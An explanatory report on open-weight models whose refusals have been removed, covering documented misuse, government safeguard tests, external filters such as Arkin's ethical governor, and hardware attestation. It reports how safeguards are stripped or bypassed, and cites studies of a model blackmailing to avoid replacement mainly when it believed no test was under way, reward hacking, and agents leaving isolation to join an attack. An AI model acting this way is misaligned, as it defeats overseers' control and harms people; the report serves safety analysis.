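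People interviewed by NPR mentioned research on cybersecurity, catching criminals and simulating terrorist attacks for police training. NPR also notes that users complain that ordinary chatbots refuse harmless requests. The developer of the removal tool objects on political grounds, saying that a few companies decide what a model may discuss and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful alone would entrench their power.

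These accounts don't show how common each reason is. Publishers write descriptions partly to promote their models, and people with criminal purposes are unlikely to disclose those purposes.

### Documented misuse

Lin and colleagues looked for such models behind commercial websites and confirmed 52 web applications that ran on models from their list. Thirty-seven offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one service. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings about these models in three underground criminal forums. Most of the listings promoted applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid criminal chatbots.

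This is evidence of services on offer and of criminal interest. Lin and colleagues did not trace any fraud or break-in to a particular model, and their category of malicious services also includes adult fiction, which is legal in many places.

The two studies also reached different results for software on GitHub. 10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues classified 14 of 229, or 6%, as malicious and described most of the others as benign. The software may have changed over time, but the studies also used different definitions and methods of classification. 10a Labs used a language model, while Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read the code and descriptions.

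Other evidence is anecdotal. According to NPR, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but his figures don't separate cases involving altered models from those involving ordinary chatbots.

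The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how much practical help 14 models gave across 20,000 evaluations based on the steps of actual crimes, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). Text-based models gave little practical help with fraud, though uncensored open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards. A model's willingness to answer is therefore a poor guide to harm, at least for fraud and for the models available then.

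### Why a release cannot be recalled

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without an internet connection or the developer's permission. The developer can delete its own page or publish a safer version, but neither changes the copies people already have, and anyone with a copy can upload it again. UK AISI wrote in July 2026 that a developer permanently loses its means of control when it releases an open-weight model.

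A developer therefore has to decide using the evidence available at the time, while attackers can use methods that appear later. Llama 2, for example, was already in circulation when researchers described how to remove the refusal direction. People can also remove a model's safeguards almost immediately after its release. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports one man's claim that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

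Very large models are harder to misuse at home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a personal computer. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier, because someone with enough hardware could still alter the model and sell access to it from a country with lax rules. He cites an experiment that removed refusals from Kimi K3's predecessor, the trillion-weight Kimi K2.

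Delay can still be useful. UK AISI points out that as long as open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, defenders with access to the closed models have time to prepare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends developing tools that trace harmful models in circulation to their origin, because prevention alone is not enough after release.

Permanence also has benefits, since a hospital or government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will withdraw it. Despite his warnings, Hadley considers open models among the most valuable developments in the field.

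### Government tests of leading open-weight models

Two government assessments in July 2026 examined the safeguards of leading open-weight models that had not been tampered with. In one, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, with overall abilities similar to those of a closed OpenAI model from December 2025.

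GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when working as an agent on 10 tasks that involved developing software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

CAISI did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The model did not refuse the exploit tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove refusals for those.

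The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

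Comparisons between US and Chinese models can reflect external filters as well as refusal training. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reported that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the US models with their providers' external filters on and the Chinese open-weight models without any, as they would run on a user's own computer. The gap in those tests therefore includes the effect of the filters as well as differences in refusal training.

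## Rule modules that sit outside the model

The filters that protected the US models in CAISI's tests are external rule modules. Such a module checks a proposed output or action against its rules, then permits, blocks or replaces it. It works only while someone runs it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Robots had separate rule modules before chatbots did. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of software that reasons explicitly about ethical concepts, traces the first example to Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described a module that limits an armed robot's use of lethal force to what the laws of war and its rules of engagement allow. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within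 safe limits.

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes lethal force, the governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It then checks these statements against two lists of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's own rules, and obligations state when the mission requires force. Let D mean that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, F_1 to F_m that a particular prohibition applies, and O_1 to O_n that a particular obligation applies. The robot may fire only if

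D and not (F_1 or … or F_m) and (O_1 or … or O_n).

One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property. When the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark, the governor blocks the shot, whatever the obligations require, and reports the rule to the planning software so that the robot or a human commander can choose another action. If the rules permit force, the governor looks for the combination of weapon and firing position with the least collateral damage, so it can also replace the proposed action with a more limited one. When no obligation applies, the robot doesn't fire. Most chatbot filters have the opposite default and let through anything they don't flag.

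*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes who controls these rules. Before a mission, the operator must read every obligation that authorises force and tick a box to accept each one. Only a human may override a prohibition, after being warned of the consequences. The design keeps machine learning out of the ethical components, except for one that may adjust the written rules between missions. People can therefore read and correct the rules, which nobody can do with a prohibition stored in a model's weights.

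Arkin's governor was a prototype that ran in a simulator. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use it. His laboratory later adapted the design to monitor interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

### Filters on hosted chatbots

A provider's chatbot filter has the same structure, with text in place of weapons. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a classification of 20 ways to govern AI systems while they are running, compares the filters of four large providers:

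- Amazon sells a filter with adjustable thresholds for several categories of harm.
- Anthropic filters on its own servers, and it can slow, suspend or end a customer's access.
- OpenAI offers a free moderation service, which the customer's own program calls before or after the main request.
- Google lets customers set thresholds for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. Its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data have no such settings.

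To see why these filters survive changes to the model, write M_θ(x) for the answer that a model with weights θ gives to a request x. Write G_φ for a filter whose own rules or weights are φ. The user receives

G_φ(x, M_θ(x)).

Fine-tuning or ablation changes the model's weights θ but not the filter's weights φ. If the original model and the altered one write the same fake bank email, the filter treats both emails the same way. But the altered model writes such emails far more often, so the filter has more of them to catch. If the provider uses the chatbot's own model to judge its answers, which is one of the designs Ansari lists, then the attacker has changed the filter's weights too.

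Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested the separation between rules and model by swapping models. They built a system in which a language model writes investment briefings about Korean companies and ordinary code checks, among other things, that each briefing gives no advice to buy or sell and reveals no internal records. They ran 30 questions three times on each of three commercial models, for a total of 270 runs. The code's checks passed every time. The parts that depended on the model varied, and only 59 to 77 of each model's 90 runs met every requirement, such as carrying the right source references. None of the three models had its refusals removed, but the result illustrates why rules outside the model don't depend on its weights.

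### Three places to enforce a rule

Ansari distinguishes enforcement inside the model's weights, in the software around the model, and on the provider's infrastructure. The software around the model includes the program that decides which tools an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as writing text) may use, and the isolated environment in which the agent runs code.

| Place of enforcement | Examples | After someone changes the weights | Who can switch it off |
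|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the weights | Trained refusals | May disappear | Anyone who can change the weights |
| Software around the model | Limits on tools, isolated environments for running code | Still works, unless the same person controls this software | Whoever runs the software |
| Provider's infrastructure | Separate moderation classifier, limits on requests, account suspension | Still works | The provider |

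Training can make refusals harder to remove, as TAR and similar defences try to do, but it can't move them out of the top row.

Ansari also rated each of his 20 measures against four possible adversaries (the model's developer, the company that deploys it, a user, and someone who fine-tunes it), each with low, medium or high resources. He rated output filtering adequate in only 2 of the 12 combinations, against a user or a deploying company with low resources, and inadequate against a fine-tuner with medium or high resources. The rating against a fine-tuner doesn't count parts that run outside the model, though Ansari notes that those parts can survive when someone alters the model. The ratings are his own judgements and don't measure how often any filter fails.

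### One altered model in three settings

Suppose someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight model and wants the fake bank email.

In the first setting, a company hosts the altered model on its servers and runs a separate filter on every answer. The model writes the email it would previously have refused to write, and the filter checks it before the customer sees it. The customer has no access to the filter's rules or weights. The company also knows which account sent the request and can suspend it. But these protections depend on the company's choices, and a host that wants customers for uncensored models may run no filter. If the customer's program has to call the filter as a service, as with OpenAI's moderation service, the customer decides whether it runs.

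A person running an open-weight model on a laptop can avoid a filter by not starting it, because the filter is a separate program. This takes no skill in machine learning. Casper and colleagues left filters out of their 16 open research problems for open-weight models because users can disable them so easily, though they think such tools can be valuable to release alongside a model. A developer also can't add a compulsory filter later, because a release is irreversible.

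In the third, the altered model plans the movements of a warehouse robot. The robot's maker has built in a governor that limits the robot to half a metre per second whenever a person is within two metres. Without its refusals, the model may plan a fast movement towards a worker, but the governor slows the robot down. The limit still applies if the owner replaces the model, as long as the maker keeps control of the governor. If the owner can install new control software, the robot is no better protected than the laptop. Arkin's design guards against casual changes by requiring special permission from two people before anyone alters the rules that encode the laws of war.

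### What a surviving filter is worth

A hypothetical calculation shows how much protection remains when a provider's filter survives and the refusals don't. Suppose users send N harmful requests, the model refuses a share r of them, and the filter misses a share m of the harmful answers. The expected number of harmful answers that reach users is

N × (1 − r) × m.

Given 10,000 harmful requests, a model that refuses 99% writes 100 harmful answers, and a filter that misses 2% of those lets 2 through. If someone removes the model's refusals, the model writes 10,000 harmful answers and the same filter lets 200 through.

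| | Filter running | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals intact | 2 | 100 |
| Refusals removed | 200 | 10,000 |

On the provider's service, the filter still cuts the altered model's harmful answers from 10,000 to 200, but that is 100 times as many as before the model was altered. On the laptop, all 10,000 get through.

The calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, so the filter misses 2% of harmful answers whether or not the model would normally have refused the request. Real safeguards probably overlap in what they miss, because a request in unfamiliar wording can be hard for both. Suppose the filter misses 30 of the 100 answers that get past the refusals, and 2% of the other 9,900 once the refusals are gone. Then 30 harmful answers reach users while both safeguards work, and 30 + 198 = 228 after the refusals are removed. The intact system lets through 15 times as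 many harmful answers as it would if the failures were independent, and removing the refusals multiplies that number by about 8 instead of 100. Changing the model could also change the style of its answers, and with it the filter's miss rate.

A provider that can tell its customers apart can also use blocked answers to decide when to suspend an account. If it suspends an account after 10 blocked answers, and the filter misses 2% of harmful answers at random, then on average only 10 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.2, harmful answers reach the customer before the suspension.

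Stricter filters block more harmless requests. Suppose the 10,000 harmful requests arrive among 10 million requests in total, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, or nearly 50,000. With the model's refusals intact, the filter stops only 98 harmful answers, so the provider has good reason to make it more lenient. Once the refusals are removed, the filter stops 9,800, and the same setting looks much more reasonable. A filter tuned for a model that refuses well may therefore be too lenient for altered copies of that model.

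### The case for enforcing rules outside the model

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that some prohibitions need external enforcement even when nobody has tampered with the weights. Their reason is that training by reward and penalty, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, can discourage a violation but can't remove it from the options a model weighs, so other rewards can outweigh the penalty.

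In simplified form, let g be the gain from breaking a rule, c the penalty that training has attached to breaking it, and q the chance that overseers notice. A model that weighs gains against costs breaks the rule whenever

g > q × c.

With a penalty of 10 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 5, so a gain of 6 makes the violation worthwhile. A higher penalty or closer supervision raises the expected penalty, but a deployed agent may still face a larger gain than any it encountered in training. Where q, the chance of detection, is zero, the penalty never applies, so training can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when someone would notice. If a task can succeed only through an unnoticed violation, the model that commits it earns more reward.

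Baum and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes behave this way. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 managed a company's affairs and could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. Afterwards, when a visible grader rewarded answers, the model answered 29% of the harmful requests that it had learned to refuse, compared with 0.7% before the training.

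The main question is whether models learn to follow a rule even when violations would go undetected. Baum and colleagues accept that a bias toward simple solutions would favor unconditional compliance, because always following a rule is simpler than first working out who is watching. They think pressure to finish tasks pushes the other way, but they don't claim to know how strongly. In a comparison they cite, only five of 25 models complied differently depending on the conditions. Newer Anthropic models also reportedly never blackmail in the simulation, after training on documents about the company's principles and stories about ethical AI. Baum and colleagues reply that this shows good behavior only where a violation would come to light. Their reply is logically sound, but it makes the claim about unobserved behavior very hard to refute. The argument about penalties also applies less to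 refusals that a model learned from example answers, since such training attaches no penalty to a violation.

For prohibitions that no gain should outweigh, they recommend making the violation impossible. For example, an agent that handles someone's email must keep private messages private. Software outside the model lets ordinary correspondence through but stops any message to a recipient the owner hasn't authorised, and a person decides on exceptions. The agent's motives then no longer matter for that rule. Testing is also easier, because the software behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. They expect competition to push companies to cut such layers because they slow a system down, so they want regulators to require them.

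Ahn and Kim ran a small experiment to test what external enforcement adds. They kept the model in their briefing system fixed and changed only how they enforced the rules. Each version handled 40 questions three times, including 10 meant to provoke a violation.

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the model | 30 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 |
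| Code that checks each answer and substitutes a safe one | 0 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 |
| Separate filter that passes, edits or refuses | 0 of 120 runs | 88 of 120 |

With written instructions alone, the model broke a rule in all 30 runs that tried to provoke it. Both external methods stopped all 30 violations. The separate filter refused 28 of those runs and also 4 of the 90 ordinary ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The other method kept every answer useful because its code could assemble a plain briefing from approved statements whenever the model's text failed a check. A general chatbot has no approved statements to fall back on, so its provider would usually have to refuse when a check failed.

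The experiment compares code with prompt instructions, which are weaker than trained refusals. Ahn and Kim also tested their own system, and the rules they used, on investment advice and internal records, suit automatic checks. The experiment supports external enforcement of narrow, well-specified rules but is much less informative about harmful requests in general.

### Where external rules fail

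A rule module can stop an action only if it recognises the action. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks of the ethical governor how anyone can ensure that a robot correctly classifies its situation. If the sensors report a civilian as a combatant with high certainty, the governor will apply its rules correctly and still permit the shot. Arkin's team acknowledged that the design assumes targets are identified accurately, and thought that technology would eventually achieve this. People can inspect the written rules, but the hardest judgement, identifying the target, comes before those rules apply.

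Baum and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents. If a prohibition concerns something that software controls, such as a file, a permission or a network connection, the software can rule out violations, provided it has no faults. If the prohibition concerns the meaning of a message, as when an otherwise ordinary email reveals a secret in different words, a module can only estimate whether a violation has occurred. Baum and colleagues leave norms against manipulation or misleading framing to training and human oversight, because nobody can list all the forbidden actions in advance.

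Many of the requests that refusals cover fall on the difficult side of that line, because harmful and harmless requests can look alike. The exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused would have been ambiguous to a text filter in this way. Arkin's robot can at least sense its surroundings, while a chatbot filter often has only the conversation.

Filters that judge meaning are usually machine-learning models themselves, so people can fool them, and anyone who can change their weights can weaken them in the same way as the model they guard. Keeping the weights on a provider's servers prevents this tampering, but people can still fool the filters. Baum and colleagues therefore want the module's core to consist of explicit rules, with learned parts only to interpret the situation. Although they don't claim that the learned parts are safe, they argue that a filter is easier to test than an agent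 because it stays fixed, and that developers can set it to pass uncertain cases to a person.

External controls can also be badly built, and they can fail at the same time as learned restraint. Baum and colleagues report that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board during a test of hacking skills, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

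### Tying enforcement to hardware

The owner of a private computer can leave a filter off, so some proposals move control into the processor. Ansari points out that nothing monitors a model running on a consumer's machine, and he sees governance of the chips as the only fallback. He cites Gomes for the view that restricting access to open-weight models merely moves the risk elsewhere unless there are also controls on hardware.

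One building block is the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the expected one. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a company can't easily pass off an altered model as the original. If the protected area also contains a filter, the fingerprint can cover that too.

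Ansari thinks this method is two to three years from practical use for checking AI services. Processors with such protected areas are already on sale, but none of the four providers gives customers this kind of proof for the models they call. Certificates that tie each answer to a specific model and request need perhaps 5 to 10 years of research. He rates the fingerprint check as adequate against a fine-tuner with medium resources and only partly effective against others.

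An outsider who sees a wrong fingerprint can refuse to deal with the service. That doesn't help when someone runs an open-weight model privately, because no outsider checks the fingerprint and the same weights run on processors without the protected area. To stop that, manufacturers would have to build chips that run only approved models. They would also need a way to distinguish harmful alterations from the harmless fine-tuning that makes open-weight models useful. A fingerprint can't do this because it shows only that the weights have changed, whether someone has adapted the model for school tutoring or removed its refusals.

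Rules that identify dangerous models by the computing they use have a different weakness. According to Ansari, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls roughly threefold each year. After three years, a model of the same ability needs about 1/27 as much, and a fixed threshold misses it. He expects the computation needed to run such models to fall too. People can also spread the work over many machines. Small altered models already run on laptops, so controls on data-centre chips alone would miss many of the altered models now available. A government that runs its own data centres might also compromise the manufacturer's keys. None of the 20 measures in Ansari's classification is adequate against an operator with those resources.

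Other objections apply even if the controls work. Checking individual requests reveals what people ask, which Ansari compares legally to surveillance of communications. Protected areas could in principle check a model without exposing the request, but no law yet provides for compulsory checks in that form. Jurisdiction is also a problem, because a request can start in one country and go to a company in a second, which uses chips from a third in a data centre in a fourth. Supporters of governing AI through computing power, such as Sastry and Heim, whom Ansari cites, warn that it needs safeguards against loss of privacy and concentration of power. A manufacturer or government that could decide which models every chip runs would have more control over AI than any provider now has over its own chatbot.
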